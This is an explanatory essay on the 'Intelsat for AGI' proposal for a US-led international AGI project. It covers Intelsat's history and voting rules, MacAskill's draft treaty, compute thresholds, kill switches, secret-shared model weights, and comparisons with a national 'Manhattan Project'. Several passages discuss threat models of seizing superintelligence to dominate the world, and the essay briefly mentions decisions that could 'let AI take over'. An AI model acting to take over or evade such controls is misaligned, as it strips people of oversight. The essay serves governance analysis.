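# "Intelsat for AGI": the proposal for a US-led international AGI project instead of a US national one

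## What was Intelsat, and why use it as a model for building AGI?

"Intelsat for AGI" is a proposal for a US-led group of allied countries to build artificial general intelligence in a single joint project. It is named after Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which set up and owned the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, proposed Intelsat as a model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), and MacAskill set out a concrete design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

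The 2025 report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI model, or a set of models, that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically valuable cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across nearly all tasks. It could follow soon after AGI, because AI systems that do AI research themselves might speed up progress enormously, a possibility called an intelligence explosion. A trained model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called model weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

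The main alternative to an international project is a national project, in which the US government would lead the building of AGI alone and its allies would have no vote. Commentators often call this a "Manhattan Project for AGI", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb.

### How Intelsat came about

The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, but the United States launched the first communications satellite, SCORE, the following year and kept its lead in communications satellites. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the country could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a Moon landing and a global satellite communications system, and Kennedy announced both to Congress in May. Satellites offered a quick victory and influence in developing countries, which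 the United States wanted to keep from turning communist and to draw away from their former colonial rulers.

The other motive was domestic. In 1960 the telephone company AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch an experimental satellite, with a working system to follow soon after. *Communications Satellites*, Whalen's history for NASA, says the request surprised the government because it had no policy on the matter. AT&T favoured satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky, so a network needs many of them as well as expensive ground stations. Since most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, officials expected an AT&T monopoly to leave poorer countries out. The military preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work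 with simpler ground stations that troops might carry.

Through 1961, the departments argued over who should own the system. Defense wanted a private owner because that would be faster, while State wanted a public one so it could handle the diplomacy itself. The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 provided for a private company under government influence, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). Telephone carriers held half its shares and the general public held the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Its mandate was to establish a global commercial system "in conjunction and cooperation with" organisations of other countries (COMSAT, 1978).

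American, European and Canadian delegates met in Rome in February 1964 to explore terms, and the agreements opened for signature in Washington on 20 August. The nineteen founding members were the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and fifteen Western European states, including the Vatican. Members funded and owned the system in proportion to their shares. They received satellite service, a return on their capital and access to technical information, and their companies could compete for contracts. COMSAT managed the system under a committee of the members.

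COMSAT launched Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, on 6 April 1965. The agreement had aimed for basic global coverage by late 1967, but Intelsat didn't reach it until July 1969, a few days before half a billion people watched the Moon landing.

The 1964 agreements were interim. They committed the parties to negotiate a permanent constitution, meant to take effect by 1 January 1970. Talks began in February 1969, but the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) did not take effect until 12 February 1973. The interim terms continued until then, which gave the United States three more years of the arrangement it preferred. The definitive agreements capped the American vote at 40%, regardless of how much the country used the system, and took management away from COMSAT after a transition that lasted until 1979. They also provided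 a way to set up regional systems, which the United States had wanted to keep out.

Competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s then gradually weakened Intelsat. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the US government's original reason for caring about it. The members privatised the organisation in 2001. A small intergovernmental body, ITSO, remains to monitor the private company's public service obligations.

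### The interim voting rules

A member's votes equalled its quota, the percentage of costs it paid. Negotiators based the first quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

MacAskill and Hadshar put the American share of the votes at 60.1% initially and at no less than 50.5% thereafter, but these figures are inconsistent. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes in total, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion to make room, so each founder was guaranteed at least 83% of its original quota. If the United States had started with 60.1%, its share could have fallen to 49.9%, and it would have lost its majority. The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*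 (1966), as the British government printed it, lists the American quota as 61.0%, which gives a minimum of 50.6%, close to the report's 50.5%.

The committee tried to act unanimously. When it failed, these rules applied:

| Type of decision | Votes needed beyond those of the US | Who could supply them in 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | None, given a quorum | Nobody needed to |
| Fourteen important matters, among them budgets, charges, large contracts and the type of satellite | 12.5 | No combination without a European member |
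| Satellite type, budget items, contracts and launches for the first global system, after 60 days without agreement | 8.5 | Canada, Australia and Japan together |

The 8.5% figure was deliberate. It was exactly the combined share of Canada (3.75%), Australia (2.75%) and Japan (2.0%), which the United States had insisted on bringing into the talks as a counterweight to Europe. The Europeans together held 30.5% and could delay a launch for two months, but they could not stop it if those three countries sided with the United States. Britain, the largest European member, held 8.4%, so its support alone was 0.1 percentage points short of what an American proposal needed to pass.

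The thresholds stayed fixed as newcomers joined and existing members' quotas shrank. With newcomers at their full 17%, Canada, Australia and Japan would have had about 7.1% combined, too little to meet the lower threshold alone. But the newcomers' votes could have met either threshold without European help. The rules therefore guaranteed that the United States would always need another member's consent on important matters, but that consent had to come from a European member only at the start. No decision could pass over US opposition, and any party could leave on three months' notice. In practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

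### The case for the model

Writers on AGI governance usually cite two other precedents, the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The Manhattan Project was military and CERN is scientific, but MacAskill and Hadshar expect AGI to be used mainly for commercial purposes, as Intelsat's communications satellites were.

One reason to use Intelsat as a model is that it shows several countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance and achieve what they set out to do. Intelsat covered the globe within five years of its founding and held a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Intersputnik, the Soviet rival founded in 1971, stayed tiny. Intelsat's record is good evidence that a multilateral body can finance and run such a system, but weaker evidence that it can invent one. COMSAT had contracted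 for Early Bird before the other countries signed, and NASA had already flown a satellite of the same general type. The near-monopoly was also partly due to American control of rockets. A 1965 presidential directive barred the launch of non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States, and Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979.

The other claim is that both the United States and its allies gained more from the joint project than they would have from the United States acting alone. This is easy to believe of the allies, who considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, and got access and a vote instead. The argument for the United States is that it must have expected to benefit, because it chose an international system when it could have gone ahead alone. COMSAT had raised $200 million in an oversubscribed share offering, and the United States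 committed itself to the international system without consulting foreign governments or facing much pressure from them.

That inference depends on how free the choice was. The historian Hugh Slotten, who has worked through the archives, agrees with part of it. In *Satellite Communications, Organizational Arrangements, and the Global Context of Entrepreneurial Activity*, he attributes the decision to policy entrepreneurs in the United States, who wanted a system open to all countries. On the terms of the partnership, Siddiqi (2025) is more critical. In *Hugh R. Slotten, Beyond Sputnik and the Space Race*, a review of Slotten's book on the subject, he writes that the United States "imposed its vision", inviting few countries from outside Western Europe and insisting on influence in proportion to investment. He thinks Slotten is too generous about American motives.

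American documents from the time show why the US made the concessions. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written for the Rome meeting, said that renting channels to the Europeans would be easier to negotiate and would leave the most control in American hands, but that a commercially viable system made some form of European participation desirable. It added that American bargaining power might be at its peak in the early years, and that the US might have to make promises about the permanent organisation in exchange for COMSAT running the interim one. A month later, *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* reported that COMSAT wanted to negotiate with countries one at a time, but the Europeans refused. They had formed a European Conference on Satellite Communications so that they could bargain as a group.

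Weighted voting did have some European support. Slotten (2015), in *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*, notes that Britain looked to the International Monetary Fund as a model and that Western Europe did better under weighted votes than most of the world. Still, the most plausible reading is that the United States freely chose an international system, then shared control to the extent that it needed European capital, customers and ground stations. This precedent makes it believable that a dominant United States would see some advantage in having partners in an AGI project, but it gives less reason to expect that partners with nothing to withhold would get real votes.

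### Why agreement came quickly

The interim agreements were signed two years after the Satellite Act and only six months after the Rome meeting. This speed matters to MacAskill and Hadshar because AGI may leave little time for diplomacy. They attribute it partly to urgency, since the US government wanted to win a victory in space, forestall AT&T, and put satellites into service before new transatlantic cables weakened the market for them.

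Having few parties also helped. Within a month of the Act, officials had decided to keep the negotiations out of the United Nations, where the Soviet Union might stall and developing countries would probably demand one vote per country. Negotiating with a European bloc reduced the number of parties further. The report describes this as preferable for the United States because it was faster, though Chayes's memorandum shows that COMSAT had to be pressured into it.

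Making the agreement interim also let everyone postpone the hardest disputes. All sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms at first in return for better ones later, and the United States could give up later influence in return for control over the early choices, above all the type of satellite. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that this trade looks worse to a government that expects its lead to grow. The leading country would expect that in an intelligence explosion, so this may be the part of the Intelsat model that applies least well to AGI.

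They also draw the lesson that founding a joint project is an opportunity to steer a technology, as the US government did when it pushed for geostationary satellites over AT&T's design. However, in its February 1964 paper, the State Department still left the choice of orbit to COMSAT, and Whalen writes that the company chose the geostationary design for several reasons, including cost.

### Four differences between satellites and AGI

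AGI is a much larger prize than satellite communications. MacAskill and Hadshar cite estimates of about $23 billion for the satellite communications market and over $600 billion for AI, and AGI could by definition do every kind of cognitive work. They think this makes agreement easier, because allies might settle for a small share. The larger prize also makes it more important to share the benefits with countries outside the project, especially those with nuclear weapons. But it also gives the United States more to lose by sharing, and MacAskill and Hadshar don't weigh that downside against the gain here.

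AGI's military importance makes Intelsat a weaker model for it. Satellites mattered to armed forces, but those forces built separate classified systems, and American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them. AGI could improve intelligence analysis, cyber operations, drone control and weapons research all at once. The report therefore suggests a narrow membership, perhaps only the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), or a few founders with full access and a wider group with less.

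Intelsat offers a precedent for withholding sensitive technology from members. Its 1964 agreement gave members royalty-free use of inventions and data from Intelsat contracts, except those concerning launchers, the one component that could also serve as a missile. The contrast with an AGI project is therefore smaller than a commenter suggested in the forum discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. The commenter wrote that Intelsat shared all its technical information, whereas an AGI project might give each founding member only an encrypted piece of the weights.

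An AGI project would also be harder than Intelsat because governments have been less involved in AI than they were in satellites. NASA and the Defense Department developed much of the early satellite technology, the US government controlled the rockets, and states had half a century of experience managing communications networks. When the report appeared in March 2025, private companies were leading AI development and owned nearly all the specialised chips. MacAskill and Hadshar expect governments to become more involved because of the energy, money and military stakes, but they do not claim to know how soon.

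For satellites, the United States needed other countries to agree to radio frequencies and ground stations, but it needed little of their technology. For AGI, it relies on the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines for producing advanced chips, on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and on researchers from many countries. This dependence gives the United States a better reason to want partners, but it also gives those partners more bargaining power. That could slow negotiations, which went quickly in 1964 partly because Europe had so little to bargain with. The partners would lose much of this power if the United States built its own chip industry or had already bought enough chips.

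MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat is still a viable model despite these differences, but they do not claim that it is clearly better than CERN or the Manhattan Project. Nor do they argue that an international project is the right way to build AGI, and they accept that concentrating the work in one project may be both undesirable and avoidable. They leave open who should belong, how to weight the votes, how to divide the benefits, and whether any mechanism could hold a member to its commitments once it had gained a decisive advantage over the others.

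## How would the project be governed, and what would hold the United States to it?

In January 2026, MacAskill proposed answers to the questions that the 2025 report left open. Forethought published his design as work in progress, with a draft treaty in plain English. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong, but he wanted a plan concrete enough to criticise.

The core idea in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and let the United States run the project day to day. MacAskill thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a while, and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

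### Members, contractors and money

Nine countries would found the organisation. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share secrets through the Five Eyes alliance. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because the production of advanced chips depends on their companies. Other countries could buy in later. So could companies, though the draft treaty invites only those with a market value above $1 trillion. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to take part.

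Investors would share the profits in proportion to their stakes, but only countries would vote. A country would need more than 1% of the investment to have a seat on the board of governors. Countries that stayed out could be "in good standing" if they did no unauthorised frontier training and did not attack members. They would receive some of the equity, restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose AI-related trade.

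The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI, and would own the resulting models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts because a project far ahead of its rivals could slow down at dangerous moments without losing its lead. He also expects AI systems that can do research to contribute a lot to safety work, so he would rather have extra time after such systems exist than before.

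The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, making a training run three times larger would put it about eight months ahead of the trend, and making it ten times larger would put it about seventeen months ahead. MacAskill would like the project to start fairly soon, because on current trends the largest run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments would struggle to fund one ten times as expensive.

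### The limit on training outside the project

Members would promise not to train any model using more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs) without the organisation's approval. Approved developers would also have to accept oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. Non-members would have to respect the same limit to stay in good standing. The project's monopoly depends on this limit, so it would fail if developers could build equally dangerous models with less computation.

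The limit is about twice the compute used in the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, xAI's Grok 4, which took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Some outsiders guessed that newer models had used more. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, speculated that Anthropic's Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP, and Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) put Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10^27. If they were right, the limit would be close to the compute used to train the strongest models of 2026.

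In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many far less. These included models that had advanced the frontier, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power.

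Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" does not rule out Mythos and its sister model Fable having used more, and he now assumes 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0. But he also estimates that new training methods cut the computation needed to about a third. A developer using those methods could match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of MacAskill's limit, without the project's permission.

The draft treaty lets the organisation change the limit as algorithms improve. But a lower limit would bring many more data centres under supervision, and the organisation would have to keep lowering it. AI companies have begun to discuss another measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) weighs limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects what a model has learned rather than the computation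 spent on it, so more efficient training would not get around the limit in the same way. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, however, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan thinks a complete scheme would have to compensate for this and other drawbacks.

### Who would win a vote

A simple majority would settle most questions. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes:

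- choosing the company that builds AGI
- constraining the "model spec", the document that sets out how the AI should behave
- deploying a model, releasing its weights or passing intellectual property to companies
- excluding a country that is willing to invest and follow the rules
- ruling on whether a non-member is in good standing
- amending the treaty and enforcing it

The project's safety policy would also need a two-thirds majority. But the list of major decisions leaves out some of the most important choices. MacAskill wants a monopoly largely so that the project can pause during an intelligence explosion, yet starting or pausing a training run is not a major decision unless the safety policy makes it one. The list also omits changing the 10^27 limit. He doesn't specify whether "deploying" a model includes using it inside the project for AI research, which is the step most likely to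 start an intelligence explosion.

Votes would follow equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Other investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages. The United States could therefore win any simple-majority vote alone, and it could veto any major decision because everyone else together would have at most 48%.

Whether it could also pass major decisions alone depends on which shares carry votes, and MacAskill leaves this unclear. Companies would have none. Countries in good standing might vote, since they would hold equity, but he lists influence over decisions as something that only members receive. He also doesn't explain whether unsold shares would count towards the total. He does not work through the possibilities himself, but his percentages give these results:

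| Shares that carry votes | Total voting equity | US share of votes | Extra equity the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares, if countries buy the whole 23% | 100% | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| Founders and countries that buy the whole 23% | 90% | 57.8% | 8 points |
| Founders and countries in good standing, if companies buy the whole 23% | 77% | 67.5% | None |
| Founders only | 67% | 77.6% | None |

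If all shares carried votes, the nine founders would together have 67%, barely more than the two thirds needed for major decisions. Any other founder with more than a third of one percent could then block an American proposal, unless the United States found votes among the remaining countries. But the United States could pass major decisions alone with its 52% if no more than 78% of the equity carried votes. That would be the case at the start if unsold shares did not count. To end this American control, other countries would have to buy just over 1% of the equity if countries in good standing voted, and over 11% if they did not. Intelsat prevented the United States from deciding alone by requiring a fixed number of votes in addition to the American ones.

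The stronger check is a separate requirement, in the main text of the proposal, that two thirds of the founding members agree to any major decision. Each founder has one vote, regardless of its equity. The United States would need the support of five of its eight partners, so any four of them could block a decision. Even if the Five Eyes countries voted together, they would still need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany. Small founders would gain the most from this rule. If the eight partners divided their 15% by the size of their economies, New Zealand would have only about 0.2%, too little for a seat on the board, but its vote would count as much as Germany's.

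The draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes. This is probably an oversight, since MacAskill presents the treaty as a more detailed version of the same proposal. Without the requirement for the founders' consent, a United States with 67.5% of the votes could choose the contractor, release the weights and rewrite the treaty by itself. Restoring the requirement would fix that, but the United States could still veto any action against it for violating the treaty, because enforcement is itself a major decision.

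### Could the partners stop an American takeover?

Voting rules restrain the United States only as long as it obeys them. Once AGI exists, an American government might seize the models and data centres. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a private company is less likely than a government to end up ruling the world with AGI, because the company's own government can monitor it and take control by force. By the same argument, the US government could take over American companies working for an international project.

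MacAskill proposes three safeguards to hold the United States to the agreement. The project would put half of its computing outside the United States, give the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches for the data centres, and encrypt the model weights so that at least six of the nine founders would have to act together to unlock them.

For the encryption, he suggests a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, which works like fitting a curve through points. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and six determine a curve whose equation has powers of x up to the fifth. The project would choose a random curve of this last kind whose value at x = 0 was the decryption key, and would give each founder a different point on it. Any six founders could combine their points to find the curve and therefore the key. Five founders would learn nothing about the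 key, because every possible key would still fit some curve through their points.

This would stop the United States from unlocking a stored copy alone. It would also let six of the eight partners unlock the model without the United States, and with half the computing on their territory, they could keep running it after an American takeover. That would counterbalance American power, but it would also give the United States a reason to reject the scheme, since its partners could use the model despite its veto.

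Encryption protects the weights less once a model is running, because a data centre needs them in usable form. The US government could seize a working copy from machines on its soil, unless the chips could keep the weights secret even from someone with physical control of the hardware. MacAskill proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible".

The kill switches have a similar weakness. American forces could surround a data centre and disconnect its switch before other governments knew. A data centre that needed a regular signal from abroad to keep running would be harder to capture, because cutting the connection would shut it down. But a foreign government could then stop the project by withholding the signal. MacAskill doesn't say how many founders would have to agree to a shutdown. If one were enough, New Zealand could halt the whole project, and the United States could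 switch off its partners' half. Requiring six to agree might delay a shutdown until it was too late.

MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". He offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own. The United States would probably find this easier to accept, but it would protect the partners less. If they owned half the chips and destroyed them, the American half would still work. Losing half its computing would set the United States back by one doubling, which Epoch AI estimates has taken about five months for the computing used in frontier training. The partners would also lose their own means of running AGI, and they might be unable to destroy their chips at all if those were in American data centres.

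None of these safeguards would cover American chips outside the project. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in the number format commonly used for training. At 40% of that speed, Colossus 2 could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in just under three weeks, and one ten times larger in a little over six months. So even if the United States lost every copy of the weights, it could train a replacement, provided it still had the researchers, data and methods.

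The model spec could provide another kind of protection. MacAskill wants it to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. A model trained this way might refuse to help with a takeover even after the United States had seized the model. But a government with usable weights could try to retrain it. The draft treaty requires models that nobody can realistically make unsafe, but it doesn't explain how to build them.

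The safeguards would therefore probably only delay a determined American government by weeks or months. A delay could still be useful, because an open breach of the treaty would give Congress, the courts, the companies' staff and other governments a chance to resist. That chance would be much smaller if AGI gave the United States an overwhelming advantage within the same few months.

### Would the United States renegotiate?

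Like Intelsat's first agreement, the draft treaty is interim. Members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. *AGI and World Government* defends a temporary arrangement on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to design good political institutions for a world with AGI, and that people will do better after more thought and with AI's help. It also recommends fixing each country's voting power in the meantime, so that no country could gain votes by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.

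The five-year clock would start only once AGI existed, which might be too late. MacAskill's definition of AGI requires a system to do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. AI could take over AI research well before it met that standard, so an intelligence explosion might be over before the clock started. An expert committee would settle any disagreement among members about whether AGI existed. The proposal doesn't list choosing the committee as a major decision, so the United States could apparently appoint it alone.

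The draft also sets few terms for the permanent agreement beyond the deadline. According to Forethought's 2025 report, Intelsat's interim agreement required the United States to convene the talks, the governing committee to set out the alternatives beforehand, and the permanent agreement to let every party contribute to policy. The AGI treaty has no comparable provisions, and MacAskill does not explain what would happen if members missed the deadline. If the interim terms continued, as they did at Intelsat, the United States would keep its 52% and its veto, and would have little reason to compromise.

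Unlike the American lead in satellites, an early lead in AGI might become permanent. *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build superintelligence could quickly automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers and stop anyone else from catching up. If the United States had taken sole control of such a project, its former partners would have nothing to bargain with by the time the talks began.

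How likely this is depends on how fast an intelligence explosion would be, how long it would last, and how far the leading project could proceed without outside help. If progress were slow enough for others to catch up, the United States might renegotiate for much the same reasons as it did with Intelsat. If progress were fast, the partners would need better terms from the start, such as an automatic cut in the American vote on a fixed date. That would remove the advantage of stalling, but the partners could not enforce the cut if the United States already controlled superintelligence.

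## Would it be safer than a US national project?

The best-known proposals for a national project came from people who feared that China would build AGI first. Gibbons (2026) quotes two of them in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

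Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller case in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would give its first owner an overwhelming military advantage, so the United States had to build it before China did. He thought AI companies guarded their secrets so poorly that only the government could keep those secrets from foreign spies. He also wanted decisions about superintelligence to go through the government's chain of command, not a start-up's CEO. Like MacAskill, he wanted a lead big enough that the project could slow down for safety.

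Aschenbrenner suggested including allies through a coalition modelled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' atomic research. The agreement's history supports MacAskill's worry that the US might defect. It gave Britain a veto over the use of the bomb, but Congress cut off most atomic cooperation in 1946, and Britain gave up the veto in 1948.

### US policy in late 2026

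The United States has not started a national AGI project, and private companies still build the frontier models. The White House links its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, as the historian Adam Tooze notes in *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (Caixin, 2026). But Malmgren's *AI is Trump’s Manhattan Project* (2026) describes the mission as an overhaul of science.

The government mostly asks those companies to regulate themselves. A June 2026 executive order requests up to 30 days to assess frontier models before their release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*), but it gives officials no power to block a launch. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution"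 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Government ownership also has supporters, though their reasons differ from the Commission's. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that in June, Trump floated a public stake in AI companies as a "partnership in this revolution". From the left, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argued that such a dangerous technology should not belong to oligarchs.

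### Critics of the race

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, other governments that know this have a strong motive to attack before that country builds it. Racing also leaves less time to keep AI under control, and winning would give the US government powers that American democracy might not survive.

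In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang similarly expect rivals to sabotage any project that tried to dominate the world, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misleading AI policy, and wants the US government to have more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. The think tank CNAS (2025) objects that AI has no endpoint comparable to building a bomb, so the first country to develop the best model might not gain the most from it.

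Most of these objections also apply to Intelsat for AGI. Unless China joined, it could find a coalition that controls the chip supply chain more threatening than the United States alone. The exception is the danger to American democracy, which foreign partners with real votes might reduce.

### Why several governments might be safer than one

Forethought develops this point in *AGI and World Government*. The argument runs as follows:

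1. If developers can align AGI, meaning make it reliably follow the goals they choose, somebody must choose the goals. The obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say, so the board would control AGI and the systems that AGI went on to build.
2. A large enough intelligence explosion would quickly turn AGI into superintelligence. The project would then have a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world completely.
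3. The project would become a de facto world government. It might give power back to others, but that would be its own choice.
4. If one government ran the project and became authoritarian, nobody could stop it. If several governments shared control, the others could oppose the one that turned.

Forethought claims only that this scenario makes an international project more desirable than it would otherwise be, and sets other considerations aside.

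The argument depends on alignment working, since a board can't rule through AI that it doesn't control. It also depends on an intelligence explosion large and concentrated enough that rivals can't catch up. Its last step assumes that the partners keep real power after superintelligence exists. This third assumption is the weakest, because kill switches and split model weights would probably only delay a determined American government. A faster explosion would make checks on that government more valuable and also harder to enforce.

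In the design he wrote for Forethought, MacAskill gives two reasons why a coalition would be less likely to turn authoritarian. Each country would demand safeguards because it feared domination by the others. And since few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, the median leader of a group is less likely to want to become one than a leader picked at random.

The second reason applies more to major decisions than to ordinary ones. On ordinary matters, the American president would decide alone, whatever the median leader thought. On major decisions, an authoritarian president would need the support of five like-minded partners out of eight. If each partner had an independent one-in-ten chance of having such a leader, the chance that at least five would have one is about one in 2,300. The real chance would be higher, because authoritarian movements spread between countries and the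 United States could bribe or threaten its partners. Even so, getting the consent of five foreign governments would be harder than acting through a national project, which would require no foreign consent.

*AGI and World Government* also compares how many people each arrangement would represent. Going from one dictator to a hundred million citizens increases the number by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone on Earth adds only about one more. Forethought uses this comparison to argue for a coalition of democracies over a global body. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

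By the same measure, however, a coalition is hardly better than a national project that stays democratic. The United States has about 340 million people, and the nine founders together have about 760 million, little more than twice as many. Nearly all the coalition's benefit comes from making dictatorship less likely. That benefit could be substantial if the national project were secret. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Vice President Harry Truman didn't learn of it until after Roosevelt died.

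### Speed and time to pause

MacAskill thinks an international project might have a larger lead over its rivals, because it would combine several countries' resources. That lead could give it more time to pause and reduce the pressure to build dangerous military applications. But he also expects more bureaucracy, which could let rivals catch up or lead to incompetent decisions, including ones that let AI take over.

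His own figures suggest the partners' money would add only a little to the lead. If the American contribution stayed the same, the other founders' stakes would increase the budget by 29%, and selling all the shares open to later investors would raise that to 73%. If computation rose in line with the budget, the extra money would put the project two to four months ahead of a national one, at the growth rate Epoch AI estimates for frontier training.

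MacAskill thinks that even pauses of a few months could be very valuable. But even negotiations as short as Intelsat's, which took six months, would use up all the time gained if a national project could start at once. The partners might contribute more through chips and people. They could promise to supply chips to the project first and refuse to supply its rivals, and their researchers might not want to work on a national project that would help the United States dominate their own countries.

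A lead also does no good unless the project uses it to slow down or pause. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Tom Davidson, warns that a government that centralises development to beat China may find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment. In an international project, partners who cared less about beating China could argue for a pause and block a model's deployment, but they could impose a pause only if the safety policy provided for it.

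A national project would be simpler to run, since one government could hire the contractor, set the rules and respond to an emergency. An international project would keep much of that simplicity, because the United States could settle ordinary matters alone. Decisions such as deployment and the safety policy would be harder, because disagreement among member countries could cause dangerous delays, though it could also prevent a dangerous mistake.

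### Would more countries mean more leaks?

One reader of the 2025 report objected that a multinational project would find it hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might rule the idea out. Hadshar replied that the project could:

- admit only a few countries
- require strong security from its contractors and from any other frontier developer in member countries, with government help
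- withhold some information from members, including complete copies of the weights

She added, crediting MacAskill, that members would have less reason to start rival programmes, whose results they might publish. She also questioned whether all diffusion was bad, since some of it could prevent a concentration of power.

These measures would make an international project more secure, but a national project could use most of them too. The additional risk comes from involving more countries. Half of the project's computing would be outside the United States, and splitting the stored weights would not protect a model while it was running there. Researchers also carry valuable methods in their heads. Bostrom worries that in an international project modelled on CERN, staff from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, could steal ideas and code as well as models.

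Adding members reduces the risk of dictatorship but makes secrecy harder, because one leak from any member is enough to expose the model's weights. If each of nine countries had an independent 10% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 61%. Strong common standards could make each country's risk much lower, but the project would still be no more secure than its least secure member.

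The claim about rival programmes applies only to countries that join. An international project would do little about China, which would have the strongest motive to steal the weights if it stayed outside. Hadshar's defence of diffusion is also hard to reconcile with the later design, which depends on a monopoly.

Secrets could also be stolen from a national project. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb so quickly without secrets stolen from the Manhattan Project. One of the spies, Klaus Fuchs, had come with the British team, but another, Theodore Hall, was American. A national project would probably still be more secure than an international one, but how much more depends on how much the partners can see and how well they protect it.

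### The objection to any single project

In December 2024, Hadshar and Davidson favoured neither kind of centralisation. Their best guess was that merging Western AGI development into one project is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, but they stressed their uncertainty.

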